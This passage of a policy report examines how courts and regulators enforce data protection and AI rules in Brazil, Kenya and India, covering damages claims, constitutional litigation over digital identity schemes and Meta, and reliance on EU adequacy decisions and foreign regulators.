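Brazil offers the best evidence because researchers survey its data protection judgments every year. *Relatório Painel LGPD nos Tribunais* (Silva, Costa and colleagues, 2026) covers 24,634 court documents from October 2024 to October 2025 that mentioned data protection law, 55 percent more than the year before. Many mentioned it only in passing, so the researchers analysed the 5,555 judgments that discussed the law in some depth and cited a specific article. An AI tool did most of the sorting, with about 94 percent accuracy in a random sample of 300. The figures count decisions rather than lawsuits, so a case that was appealed may appear twice.

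Of these judgments, 2,179 dealt with whether an organisation was liable for misusing or failing to protect data. About 45 percent of them, or roughly 980 in one year, awarded moral damages, which compensate for distress, humiliation and other non-financial harm. By comparison, the ANPD has made about ten first decisions in its history.

Almost all the claimants were individuals, and the most common defendants were banks, credit databases and online platforms. Typically, a fraudster had used someone's personal data to make a fake bill or phone call convincing. Judges asked what the fraudster had known. Claims often failed if it was only a name and phone number, because that data could have come from anywhere. If the fraudster knew the exact amount of a debt or a contract number, judges tended to infer that the company had leaked it.

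The awards are small for a large company. In one case a court in Minas Gerais upheld an award of R$10,000 to a girl after fraudsters took over her Instagram account and cheated her followers. But many small awards can add up. Suppose a company loses the data of a million customers, one in a thousand sues, 45 percent of those win, and the average award is R$5,000. The company would pay R$2.25 million. The ANPD can fine a company at most R$50 million for one infraction, so the chance of that fine would have to be 4.5 percent for its expected cost to be as high. The ANPD's record before 2026 suggests a much lower chance. If only one customer in 100,000 sues, though, the company would pay R$22,500.

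Private claims can also make public bodies pay, which the ANPD cannot do. In judgments about Brazil's national social security institute, courts held it liable in about a third of cases, rejected the claim in about a third, and decided that they lacked jurisdiction in the rest.

One man began receiving calls from lenders after the institute granted his mother a survivor's pension. The judges inferred a leak from the timing and from the number of lenders who knew about the pension, and upheld an award of R$2,500. They also cited the ANPD's earlier sanction against the institute as evidence that data had leaked, so the regulator's work made his claim easier to prove.

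### Does a leak prove harm?

Unlike most fraud victims, most people whose data is leaked cannot show that they lost money, so their claims depend on whether judges will treat the leak itself as harm. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ), which settles such questions of federal law, has given different answers.

In March 2023 the Second Panel of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ) held in *AREsp 2130619* that a leak of ordinary personal data does not by itself entitle anyone to moral damages, and that the person has to prove the exposure harmed them. Lower courts often follow this ruling, but when the leak involves sensitive data, such as health information, they usually award damages and often presume the harm.

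In STJ (2024), the Third Panel presumed harm where a credit database had disclosed people's registration details to outside clients without consent, even though the data were not sensitive. It repeated this view in August 2025, reasoning that losing control over one's data is itself an injury. Three months later, in the STJ's *Recurso Especial nº 2221650* (2025), the Fourth Panel required proof of harm for similar conduct.

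The 2023 and 2024 rulings conflict less than they seem to, because failing to keep a hacker out is different from passing data on as part of a business. The positions of the Third and Fourth Panels are harder to reconcile. In December 2025 the court chose two appeals about credit databases as test cases, whose rulings bind the lower courts (Theme 1404; TJBA, 2025). The court has been cautious about moral harm in health insurance, holding that an insurer's wrongful refusal of cover does not prove such harm by itself (STJ, 2026).

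If every leak entitled each victim to R$1,000, a leak affecting a million people could cost a company R$1 billion, twenty times the ANPD's maximum fine for one infraction. But if victims must always prove distress, a company that leaks ordinary data faces little risk of paying damages unless fraud follows. A reasonable compromise would be to award each victim a small fixed sum for a proven breach, with a limit on the total for each incident.

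### The São Paulo metro

In 2018 ViaQuatro, the private operator of a São Paulo metro line, installed interactive doors with cameras at some of its stations. The cameras estimated passengers' age, gender and emotional reaction to advertisements, and the company planned to use the results to tailor what the screens showed. AdMobilize, an American developer, supplied the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Metro facial biometrics, emotion, gender detection system legitimacy disputed in Brazil court*. Supporters of the technology maintained that it used no personal information.

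Idec, the consumer association that later complained about WhatsApp, brought a public civil action that year. The data protection law was not yet in force, and the ANPD opened two years later. IRIS, a Brazilian research institute that gave an opinion in the case, explains that Idec relied on consumer law as well as the rules on personal data.

According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022), the court required passengers' consent for any software that recognises or detects faces, and ordered the operator to stop using the technology. Covering detection mattered because the system could infer a passenger's mood without identifying them.

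The first judgment also awarded R$100,000 in collective moral damages. On 10 May 2023 the appeal court raised this to R$500,000, payable to a public fund and not to passengers (Idec, 2023). The company could still appeal. The award was about 35 times the ANPD's fine against Telekall, but probably modest for a metro operator.

No individual passenger would have found this case worth bringing, because each lost almost nothing and few could have known what the cameras were being used to infer. The association needed lawyers and about five years, but it obtained an order that protected everyone who used the line. Idec and federal prosecutors later brought the same kind of action against WhatsApp over its 2021 terms. In a separate suit, public defenders and associations sued the state-owned metro company (TJSP, 2022).

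### Do companies change or only pay?

Silva and colleagues found that judges rarely discussed encryption, authentication or other specific safeguards, and that many judgments did not explain what the company should have done. A bank can therefore treat the awards as a running cost. Repeated awards may still persuade it to spend more on security, but the study cannot show this because the researchers counted judgments, not leaks.

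Courts do identify the fault in a few cases. In Santa Catarina, a fraudster got into an electricity company's system, changed a business customer's email address and sent it a convincing fake bill. The court relied on an expert's report to conclude that the company should have confirmed the change with the customer or required an extra login check. Any company that read the judgment would know which safeguards to add.

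Damages may discourage companies from reporting leaks, because a company that notifies its customers also alerts possible claimants. Of the 2,405 judgments about security incidents, only 41 cited the duty to notify the ANPD and the people affected. Judges generally neither held a company liable just for staying silent nor excused one that gave prompt notice. They could correct this by reducing awards against companies that gave prompt notice and increasing them against those that hid a leak.

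An order to stop is more likely to change a company's conduct. The metro ruling covered the whole system, but an individual usually wins an order covering only their own account or data. Presumed harm could also change an entire business, because a credit database that owed money to everyone whose details it disclosed would have to ask for consent or stop disclosing them.

Access to compensation is uneven too. The state courts of São Paulo, Minas Gerais and Paraná issued 59.5 percent of the judgments on security incidents, although those states have less than 40 percent of Brazil's population. Some of the difference may come from how well each court publishes its decisions. People elsewhere may also have fewer lawyers who take such cases, or know less about their rights.

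### Inconsistent rulings

Critics of mass private claims object that hundreds of judges will decide the same question differently, and the social security cases support that objection. In September 2025 another appeal panel for federal small claims in São Paulo rejected a claim much like that of the man whose mother had received a pension. It held that offers of credit did not prove a leak, and that the institute was the wrong defendant because a state-owned IT company managed the data.

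Sometimes the facts do explain the difference. The day before that ruling, a third panel found the institute liable to a woman because the messages she received mentioned the rejection of her maternity benefit application, which only the institute and those handling data for it should have known about.

Inconsistent rulings hurt claimants more than large defendants. A bank with thousands of cases can predict its average bill even when judges disagree, while a customer with one case could get R$10,000 or nothing. But a regulator that decides very few cases offers little guidance either. Test cases can settle recurring questions, although the STJ took more than two years after its 2023 ruling to choose appeals on credit databases as test cases.

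Brazilian courts are also considering how to reduce the number of claims. Palhares describes a public hearing at the STJ on whether consumers must show that they tried to settle out of court before suing. A bulletin from the federal prosecutors (MPF) sets out an intermediate position, which would allow the requirement only where the complaint channel is free, accessible and obliged to reply, with exceptions for urgent cases. That condition is sensible, because otherwise a company could block lawsuits by ignoring its customers.

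### Compensation in India and Kenya

India's 2023 data protection law moves away from private claims. Penalties that the Data Protection Board imposes will go into the Consolidated Fund of India, the government's general account. In May 2027, when its main duties take effect, the law will also repeal section 43A of the Information Technology Act 2000, which makes companies compensate people harmed by their negligent handling of sensitive data.

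A company pays the same amount whether the money goes to the state or to victims. But if it goes to the state, victims have one less reason to complain, and the Board depends on their complaints.

Consumer tribunals can still award compensation for poor service, and the 2023 law's bar on lawsuits refers to civil courts. Companies will probably argue, however, that disputes over data now belong to the Board. Consumer law also generally protects people who paid for a service, so it may not help users of a free app or someone whose loan application a lender's software rejected.

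In Kenya, people have the cheaper option of complaining to the ODPC instead of going to court, and the ODPC has ordered companies to compensate them. It awarded KSh 1.25 million against a clinic over its security cameras, more than all the fines it collected in the year to June 2025. That award was a quarter of the maximum fine, so several successful complainants could cost a company more than the maximum fine would.

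The High Court has since set that award aside, and the judge remarked that the ODPC has no express power to award damages, which puts this route in doubt. If other courts agree, people may have to get a finding from the ODPC and then sue separately for the money, which few would do over a small sum. Parliament could prevent this by adding that power when it amends the Act.

### When nobody knows a system was used

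Private claims can work against AI systems when a person encounters the decision directly. In Minas Gerais, a rental company confirmed a woman's online car reservation but turned her away at the counter because of an "internal data analysis". The company said data protection law prevented it from explaining. The judge ruled that the law instead entitles people to information about automated decisions and a review of them, and awarded her damages.

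Ride-hailing drivers know that something has happened when they cannot log in. The STJ has held that a platform may suspend a driver without notice if there is a risk to users or the platform, but must then give the driver reasons and a chance to contest the decision. Some lower courts order platforms to restore accounts and pay damages, while others require drivers to prove that they first asked for a review.

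Many AI harms are hard for victims to detect. A job applicant may not know that software rejected the application, and a borrower cannot tell that a model raised the interest rate. A harm may also show up only in data about a group. Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital system, missed a disproportionate share of younger women in danger, according to an Eticas audit. A woman it missed could not see this pattern in her own medical record, and even if she learned of it, she would struggle to prove that an alert would have prevented the harm.

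Individual claims can compensate people for faults in AI systems that somebody else has found, but they are a poor way to find unknown ones. Associations can do more, as Idec did in the metro, but they also need a journalist, employee, auditor or regulator to tell them where to look.

### Rules on proof that would help

Companies should have to tell people, without waiting for a request, when a system contributed to a decision about them and give the main reasons. Brazilian law gives people a right to ask about the criteria, but that right is of little use to someone who does not know a system was involved. The Superior Court of Justice (STJ) has long allowed lenders to calculate credit scores without consent, but consumers can ask which information the score used. A short notice with each credit refusal would make that right easier to use.

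Judges can also require a company to prove its side. Brazil's law allows this when a claim is plausible, or when the claimant lacks the means to prove it or would find that excessively expensive. In a December 2024 case about customer data stolen by hackers, the STJ held that the company had to show that its security was effective or that the attack alone caused the harm. In the Instagram case, the platform lost partly because it could not explain how the fraudsters got in.

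Even under this rule, the claimant must prove harm and connect it to the company. A judge dismissed one claim over a large 2021 data leak for lack of proof, but in April 2025 an appeal court in Pernambuco reinstated it, holding that claimants must have a chance to gather evidence. In September the same court rejected another claim over the leak because the claimant could not show that the data had come from the credit bureau Serasa.

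Courts should be able to order companies to disclose the data an AI system used about the claimant, the model version and a record of the decision. If a company has destroyed those records or refuses to produce them, the judge should presume the system caused the decision unless the company proves otherwise. A court-appointed expert could examine trade secrets privately. Small companies would need simpler record-keeping duties, or the cost could outweigh the benefit.

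Associations need access to group results as well as individual records, because one rejected applicant's record cannot show that a model rejects women more often than men. Regulators can help by publishing audits and findings that claimants may use in court. The ANPD's sanction against the social security institute helped people who had no connection to the original case.

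## What can public-law litigation achieve?

In public-law litigation, people ask a court to review or stop something the state has done, or to enforce a constitutional right, whereas most private claims seek money from a company. These cases matter most against governments, because data protection regulators have the least power over them. Brazil's agency cannot fine a public body, and India's government can exempt its own agencies from the data protection law, but a judge can still stop a programme that breaches the constitution. Kenya has the fullest record of such cases. Anyone there can sue in the public interest, and Kenyans were doing so before the country had a data protection commissioner.

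### Kenya's digital identity scheme

In December 2018 Kenya's Parliament changed the law on registering citizens to centralise the government's identity records in a system known as Huduma Namba, Swahili for "service number". Officials collected personal and biometric data across the country in March 2019. People without a number would have been unable to use many government services, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Nubian Rights Forum et al. v. the Honourable Attorney General of Kenya*.

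The Nubian Rights Forum, a community organisation, had already sued, along with a human rights charity and the state's human rights commission. According to *HUDUMA NAMBA JUDGEMENT SUMMARY* (Mutung'u and Satar, 2020), three petitions were filed in January 2019, and interim orders in April let part of the project continue. The court held a hearing in September and gave its judgment on 30 January 2020.

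In *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020), the High Court of Kenya ruled that collecting DNA and GPS coordinates was intrusive and unnecessary, and unconstitutional unless a law specifically authorised it. The court allowed the rest of the Huduma scheme to proceed only after the state had enacted an "appropriate and comprehensive regulatory framework" (order reproduced in Vellum's *What next for Huduma Cards*).

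Parliament had passed the Data Protection Act while the case was pending. The government then made regulations on civil registration data, and on 18 November 2020 the interior minister announced the rollout of Huduma identity cards. The Act requires an impact assessment before any high-risk processing, and the government had not done one.

In *Republic v Mucheru* (2021), the Katiba Institute, which researches and litigates constitutional questions, went to the High Court of Kenya with the scholar Yash Pal Ghai. Immaculate Kassait, the new data commissioner, objected that they should have complained to her office first. Justice Jairus Ngaah accepted this objection for Ghai, who could have complained about his own data and had not asked the court for an exemption. He rejected it for the institute, which had no personal data in the system at issue and so could not complain to her. The same reasoning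 helped the institute sue over Worldcoin's iris scans.

Kassait also argued that the Act did not cover data collected before it took effect. The judge replied that she could not rely on the Act's complaints procedure while denying that the rest of it applied. He added that the right to privacy came from the constitution, so the Act placed no new burden on the state. On 14 October 2021 he quashed the rollout and ordered the government to assess the risks before it processed the data or issued cards.

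Kassait's office could have demanded the same assessment in an enforcement notice. But it was new and short of money, and the case was against two cabinet ministers, on whom the judge did not depend for funding.

The government asked the Court of Appeal to suspend the order. The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety* reports that the judges refused because the state had come too late and was already complying. The Open Society Justice Initiative says in an undated account that the assessment never took place. Both accounts could be true if officials had only begun the work when the appeal judges considered the request.

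Maisha Namba, a new scheme with a chip card, a digital identity and a national population register, replaced Huduma Namba. The High Court ordered a pause to that one as well, again because there was no impact assessment. *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*, a University of Copenhagen news item, calls the earlier ruling the beginning of the end for Huduma Namba. The litigation therefore stopped a national programme, which the data protection office had not tried to do, but it didn't get ministries to assess risks first. An assessment costs very little compared with a national identity system, so lack of money is a poor excuse for omitting it twice.

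### Can a court make the state build a regulator?

Kenya's 2020 ruling also gave the government a reason to get its data protection office running. The Act had created the office, but Kenya had no commissioner until November 2020, as ARTICLE 19 notes. The government announced the cards that same month. It might have filled the post anyway, but the timing suggests that it wanted to show the court a working framework.

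India's Supreme Court took a more direct approach in its 2017 privacy ruling by telling the government to write a data protection law. Nine years later, the Board that should enforce that law still had no members. The Indian government lost nothing by this delay, whereas delay in Kenya held up a project the Kenyan government wanted.

Indian judges could copy the Kenyan approach. If a High Court found a new state database too risky to run unsupervised, it could forbid the ministry to start it until the Board had members. So far, at least one court has instead sent a petition, Parth Sharma's about Instagram's encryption, to the empty Board. Kenyan judges also expect individuals to complain to the regulator first, but they can legally exempt people who ask, and the regulator having no members would be an obvious reason to do so.

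Constitutional petitions will remain necessary in India even when all the Board's seats are filled, because the Board will have little power over police facial recognition. People who object to the technology will usually have to go to a High Court.

### Suing Meta in Kenya

Kenyans also use constitutional petitions against private companies, and three suits test whether a foreign company can avoid the country's courts. Two concern a centre in Nairobi where workers for Sama, an American outsourcing firm, reviewed violent and disturbing posts for Facebook. Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, union busting and poor mental health support. In early 2023 Sama announced it was closing the centre, and more than 180 moderators sued over their dismissal. They say Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.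 ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* puts the claim at 1.6 billion dollars and reports that Meta and Sama have defended their employment practices.

Meta replied that it was based in America and Ireland, did no business in Kenya and had never employed the moderators. Labour court judges refused to remove it from the cases, and appeal judges dismissed its appeals against both decisions in September 2024.

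In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), the Court of Appeal of Kenya held that whether Meta does business in Kenya, whether it employed the moderators and whether the alleged violations took place there are questions of fact that need evidence and a full trial. Meta can therefore make the same arguments at trial and could still win on them. This makes the ruling narrower than news reports suggested when they said the judges had ruled that Meta could be sued in Kenya.

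The moderators did gain the chance to test Meta's claims. In April 2026 the labour court summoned a Meta director for cross-examination on her sworn statement that the company had no part in hiring or dismissing them, which the moderators call misleading. It also summoned people who had given statements for Sama and for the occupational safety authorities, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). Brazil's data protection agency, by contrast, had to accept a signed declaration that Meta had stopped training its AI on Brazilians' posts.

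The third suit concerns the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. In November 2021, three weeks after Facebook posts began linking Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, to the rebels, gunmen killed him outside his home. His son Abrham sued in December 2022, together with the Katiba Institute and Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International adviser who says similar posts made it unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia. They argue that Facebook's algorithms amplified the hatred. They want Meta to demote such content, hire enough moderators who speak the right languages, and pay into a victims' fund. Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2024) puts the fund at 200 billion shillings (1.6 billion dollars).

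In April 2025 Justice Mugambi refused to strike out the case and referred it to a bench of at least three judges. According to the Katiba Institute, the questions he sent them include how far platforms are responsible for human rights violations that result from their use of AI, whether their algorithms discriminate between regions, and whether Kenyan courts may rule on digital decisions made in Kenya that harm people elsewhere. Kenya's data protection office would struggle to take up these questions, since most of them fall outside data protection law.

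Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, attributes the court's jurisdiction to the Nairobi review centre, which was operating when the petitioners sued. Meta's contractor, Sama, stopped the work three months later. The court has yet to decide at trial whether Meta's conduct had a strong enough link to Kenya (Global Freedom of Expression, *TEKLE FISSEHA MENGISTU AND KATIBA INSTITUTE AND 1 OTHERS VS GLOBAL WITNESS*, 2025). A platform that had never used a Kenyan contractor would probably be harder to sue in Kenya, however many Kenyans used it.

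A Kenyan bill would shield foreign companies from lawsuits over work they outsource. The Senate majority leader introduced it in November 2024, soon after Meta lost its appeals, and it would make the local outsourcing firm solely liable for such claims, according to The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*. Technology workers asked the High Court to stop the bill, and Radio Generation's *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms' immunity law* reports that the Senate called their petition speculative. The bill was before the National Assembly in July 2026, according to Kipruto (2026), *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*. If it passes, future moderators may win judgments that only a contractor has to pay, and a contractor can close its operation, as Sama's case shows.

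### Do governments and companies obey?

Nobody seems to have counted how often governments and companies obey such rulings, and there are too few Kenyan cases to give a rate. Those cases do suggest that judges find it easier to stop something than to get something done. The ministries that lost the Huduma case asked the appeal court for permission to carry on with the cards instead of ignoring the judge. They were much less reliable about the assessment Justice Ngaah ordered. His order set no deadline for it and named nobody to check it.

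Worldcoin eventually obeyed the court order to delete its iris data. The order set a deadline and had the data protection office supervise the deletion. Courts have no inspectors of their own, so even a small regulator can make their orders more effective.

The moderators had less success. In June 2023 Justice Byrum Ongaya ordered Sama to keep paying them and Meta to provide psychiatric care until the case was over. Dozens went unpaid, but in December another judge found that Meta had not deliberately disobeyed the order, according to DW's *Kenya* (2023). In September 2024 the Court of Appeal set Ongaya's orders aside. *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* (Muthoni, 2024) reports that the appeal judges thought it unfair to issue them before hearing the companies. Judges who skip a hearing to help people quickly risk having their orders overturned before those people benefit.

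### Delay

The first identity case took a year, but Motaung has waited four and a half years without a trial. Much of the difference comes from who is being sued. A government cannot argue that it is outside Kenya, while Meta disputed jurisdiction, appealed, and then asked the labour court to pause the case for a further appeal to the Supreme Court. The judge refused that request, Mwananchi reported. Motaung did not get permission to serve the papers on Meta abroad until January 2024.

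Mediation used up more time. Toussaint Nothias, a researcher at New York University, quotes the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, saying the companies were "buying time". DW reported that the talks collapsed after the moderators rejected an offer as too low. The court then postponed rulings due in February 2026. One moderator said in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) that the long case had made it harder for her to find work and support her family. In April, the parties were still waiting for a hearing date. The Ethiopian case was due back in court on 12 November 2026, almost four years after it began, for a hearing on whether the petitioners could add new evidence.

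Later claimants may not have to wait as long. The 2024 appeal ruling requires lower courts to leave disputed facts about a company's presence for trial, so a foreign company has less to gain from fighting over them first. Interim orders can protect people in the meantime, provided judges hear the other side. Neither helps moderators who need treatment now. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that another 30 have sued for 3.6 billion shillings. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026) reports that a campaign group was still calling for compensation in November.

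### Dependence on a few organisations

The Katiba Institute took part in the Huduma card, Maisha Namba, Worldcoin and Ethiopian cases. Mutemi has led all three suits against Meta, with support from Foxglove, a British non-profit. If one or two of these groups lost their funding or changed their priorities, Kenya would have far fewer cases. Even groups that win may have to cover their own legal costs, as the institute did when Justice Ngaah made no order on costs.

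Regulators, like public-interest groups, choose their cases and run out of money, so these limits are a weak reason to prefer regulators to litigation. Judges could ease the funding problem by awarding costs to groups that win public-interest cases. They can also keep a case going when the petitioner wants to drop it. In April 2026 a Kenyan consumer federation tried to withdraw its petition against an agreement to share health data with the United States, and the judge refused, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*. She held that courts must keep control of public-interest constitutional petitions. Nigeria's data protection commission, by contrast, was able to settle its case against Meta.

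A Lagos judge has since ruled on the issue in that settlement, holding in September 2026 that a contract with users is not a legal ground for profiling them for advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*).

### Technical understanding

A judge can see that an impact assessment is missing without engineering knowledge. The rulings on the Huduma card and Worldcoin both rested largely on missing documents. But a ministry could satisfy the court's order by filing a thorough-looking assessment of a bad system. Someone with technical skill has to read the assessment, and a court can require the regulator to do so.

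The Ethiopian case will be much harder. The judges must decide whether Facebook's ranking system spread the posts further than they would otherwise have gone, and whether that contributed to a murder. Meta holds most of the evidence. The petitioners can use internal documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which became public in 2023, but the court will probably need its own experts and an order for records of how the posts spread.

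### Judges as policymakers

Critics can fairly say that judges make policy from whichever disputes reach them, and that different judges make different policy. Kenya's High Court prohibited a state system for monitoring mobile phones, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision, which the legal scholar Charles Khamala regards as a problem for privacy. In 2026 the High Court ruled against a cybercrime committee's power to restrict online content, according to the petitioners' account in ARTICLE 19's *PRESS RELEASE ON LANDMARK HIGH COURT VICTORY FOR DIGITAL RIGHTS* (2026). A ministry planning a new system would struggle to predict how the courts would treat it.

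In the identity rulings, the judges barred two kinds of data, required a legal framework and told the government to follow a statute that Parliament had written. They left most of the policy to others, including whether Kenya should have a digital identity system. Parliament can also respond to a ruling it dislikes by passing new legislation, as the bill on outsourcing attempts to do. The bill would settle who pays when a foreign company's contractor harms its workers, a question that Kenya's courts have spent four years preparing to hear.

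## How far can a country rely on regulators and evaluators abroad?

Kenyan judges have spent years deciding whether they can try a company based in America and Ireland. Regulators in those countries clearly have jurisdiction, and some have staff and expertise that a small authority could never afford. A country with weak enforcement can try to benefit from regulation abroad in four ways. Companies may apply EU rules to all their users worldwide. The European Commission may issue an adequacy decision after examining the country's own system. Foreign authorities may help with an investigation. Or the country's regulator may base its own decision on a foreign authority's assessment while remaining responsible for the result, which medicines regulators call reliance.

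### When companies follow EU rules everywhere

*The Rise of AI Authorities?* (Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and da Rosa Lazarotto, 2026) lists the conditions behind the Brussels effect. The EU needs strict rules, institutions able to enforce them and a large market that companies cannot easily leave. Running different standards in different places must also cost companies more than applying one everywhere.

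That last condition often fails in data protection, because a company usually knows where its users live. In April 2018, a month before the GDPR took effect, Reuters reported that Facebook was moving about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its American one, which put them outside the new law. Its subsidiary WhatsApp distinguished between users in a similar way in its 2021 terms.

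A developer usually trains a model once and sells it in many countries, so any safety training it adds to satisfy European regulators also reaches users in Nigeria. But notices about automated decisions, ways to object to them and human reviews are separate from the model, so a company can offer them only in some countries. EU rules may therefore improve the models a poorer country imports without improving how companies there treat people affected by automated decisions.

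A government outside the EU can get more out of the EU's AI Act by asking for the technical documentation that the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to write. A Kenyan ministry or bank could require those documents before buying any such system that is also sold in Europe, which would take no new law and no help from a foreign regulator. Saverino and colleagues expect the Act to spread more through countries copying it than through its direct legal force, but they think it is too complex and expensive to be a universal template. A country that copied it without the staff to apply it would gain little.

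### The EU's verdict on Brazil

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission adopted an adequacy decision for Brazil, and Brazil adopted a matching one for the EU the next day. Businesses, public bodies and researchers can now send personal data in both directions without additional safeguards (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*). Brazil is the third Latin American country with this status (Baladi, Lukic and Hubert, 2026, *What Brazils Adequacy Status Will Mean For EU Data Flow*).

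The European Commission had to judge whether the ANPD enforces the law in practice. In its decision, published on EUR-Lex, it credited the agency with "a strong record of enforcement". It cited, among other evidence, 141 staff at the end of 2023, a budget of R$18 million for 2025 and fines totalling R$14,400 on one company. Yet the agency had not decided any sanctioning proceedings in 2025.

The verdict is easier to defend if interim orders count as enforcement. The Commission cited the order that stopped Meta training AI on Brazilians' posts, and it noted that people can also sue for compensation or use consumer law. Brazilian courts make hundreds of such awards each year. Even so, "strong" was a generous description of an agency whose fines until then had amounted to less than the price of a small car. The fine against TikTok's owner came seven months later.

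The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, was more cautious. Its *Opinion 28/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025) found Brazil's rules closely aligned with the GDPR but asked the Commission to clarify or monitor several points. Brazilian law lets the ANPD request an impact assessment, but it does not clearly require a controller to carry one out before high-risk processing. It also lets companies withhold some information as a commercial secret from the people concerned and, in some cases, from the regulator. Both gaps matter for AI. For example, a lender could argue that its scoring model is a trade secret.

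The Board worked from the Commission's draft and documents on Brazilian authorities' websites. This is a reasonable way to find out what a country's rules require, but it would not uncover a backlog of cases. An adequacy decision is therefore good evidence about a country's law but much weaker evidence about its enforcement.

The decision could still strengthen the agency over time. The Commission must review it within four years and can suspend or repeal it, so a Brazilian government that cut the agency's budget or left its board empty would put trade with Europe at risk. The EU's patience with Argentina suggests that it may not carry out that threat. Because its task is to protect Europeans' data, the Commission also has little reason to care about facial recognition in Paraná's schools, and Kanstinger notes that the decision does not cover transfers for law enforcement.

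### Kenya's negotiations with the EU

Kenya is close to a similar arrangement. In *Joint press statement*, McGrath and Kassait (2026) announced on 16 November that the EU and Kenya were advancing towards mutual adequacy, the first such partnership between the EU and an African country. Eight days later, the European Commission reported in *EU and Kenya hold successful digital dialogue* that the two sides had finished the technical negotiations and would begin the formal steps towards adoption. Brazil's formal procedure in the EU took less than five months, so Kenya could have its decision by mid-2027 if nothing goes wrong.

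According to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026), outsourcing firms, financial services, researchers and technology companies are expected to gain because they could handle Europeans' data with fewer legal hurdles. The outsourcing industry also employed Facebook's moderators in Nairobi, and a data deal will not settle who is responsible for how such workers are treated.

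The Commission has more influence over Kenyan law now than it will have after its adequacy decision. The EU's legal test is whether a country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to its own, and Kenya's cap on fines is far below the GDPR's. The Commission could ask Kenya to change one phrase in its law so that the cap is the higher, rather than the lower, of KSh 5 million and 1 percent of turnover. The change would cost the Kenyan government nothing and would protect Kenyans as well as Europeans. If the Commission accepts the current cap, Kenya loses its strongest outside incentive to remove it.

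### Getting help with a case

Immaculate Kassait, the commissioner who negotiated with the EU, left office in November worried about cases that adequacy would not help with. When asked whether Kenya had enough control over data held by foreign companies, she said, "It's a yes and no," according to a Capital FM article republished by allAfrica. She blamed both Kenya's limited technical expertise and its dependence on foreign platforms. She favoured mutual legal assistance and the Malabo Convention as remedies, but work on both was unfinished when she left.

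Only members of the African Union can join the convention, so it could help Kenya pursue a lending app run from another African country but not a company in California. To pursue the California company, Kenya would need an agreement with the United States, or at least a working relationship with an American regulator.

Richer countries lack such agreements too. Italy's data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, 20 million euros and ordered it to delete the data it had collected in Italy. More than two years later, the company had neither paid nor deleted anything. Guido Scorza, one of the authority's commissioners, told a 2025 conference that Clearview had never responded and that there was no international convention to make an American company carry out an Italian decision, IAPP reported. Countries can still block a service within their borders.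 Italy blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, whose developer said that the GDPR did not apply to it, and Indonesia later blocked Grok.

Cooperation works better where the law requires it. Under the GDPR, an EU authority must answer another's request for help within a month. Regulators in Africa and Latin America rely mostly on voluntary networks, such as the Network of African Data Protection Authorities, founded in 2016, and the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, founded in 2003. The Ibero-American network links Latin American authorities with those of Spain and Portugal, and in May 2023 it announced a coordinated inquiry into ChatGPT. Neither network can fine a company or give it orders, so both depend on their members' powers.

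These networks could save their members a lot of work if one authority investigated and the others used its file. Nigeria's consumer and competition authority spent 38 months on its case against WhatsApp's 2021 terms. A Kenyan investigator who could read that file would need to establish only what was different in Kenya, such as how many people the terms affected. Secrecy rules may prevent authorities from sharing evidence, so they would have to agree on how to share it before a case begins.

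### Why European fines go unpaid

Ireland's Data Protection Commission makes the European decisions that other countries would most like to rely on, because of the companies it supervises. By 20 April 2026 its fines came to €4,038,254,500, according to its own list. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reported in January that it had collected about €20 million over six years, or half of one percent. Of the more than €530 million it imposed in 2025, it had collected €125,000.

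Irish law causes most of the delay. A data protection fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, even if the company does not appeal, and an appeal postpones payment until the court has ruled. The regulator told RTÉ that most of the cases were under appeal, so the unpaid fines are not necessarily lost. If a company paid the full amount after five years, and could earn 5 percent a year on the money in the meantime, the delay would reduce the cost of the fine by only about a fifth, which matters less than how many of the fines the courts uphold.

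A country that relies on Irish regulators benefits from their findings sooner than from their fines. A Nigerian or Brazilian regulator can cite an Irish decision on the day it appears, but should not assume that the decision has changed the company's behaviour.

European enforcement of AI rules is also behind schedule. The AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce it, and many missed the deadline. Saverino and colleagues warn that member states with fewer resources may struggle to put the Act into practice. A country that left AI supervision to Europe would depend partly on authorities that European governments were slow to set up.

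### How medicines regulators rely on each other

Medicines regulation has the best-developed model of reliance. Few countries have the resources to assess every drug from scratch, so the World Health Organization published *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* in 2021. The document defines reliance as giving significant weight to another authority's assessment while remaining responsible for the decision. Under recognition, by contrast, a country accepts the other authority's decision as its own.

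According to the guidance, reliance suits every regulator, including the richest. Each country decides for itself, within its own laws, when to rely and on whom, and should do so consistently and openly. A regulator also needs enough competence to understand the assessments it uses, so a country that relies on others still has to hire some experts.

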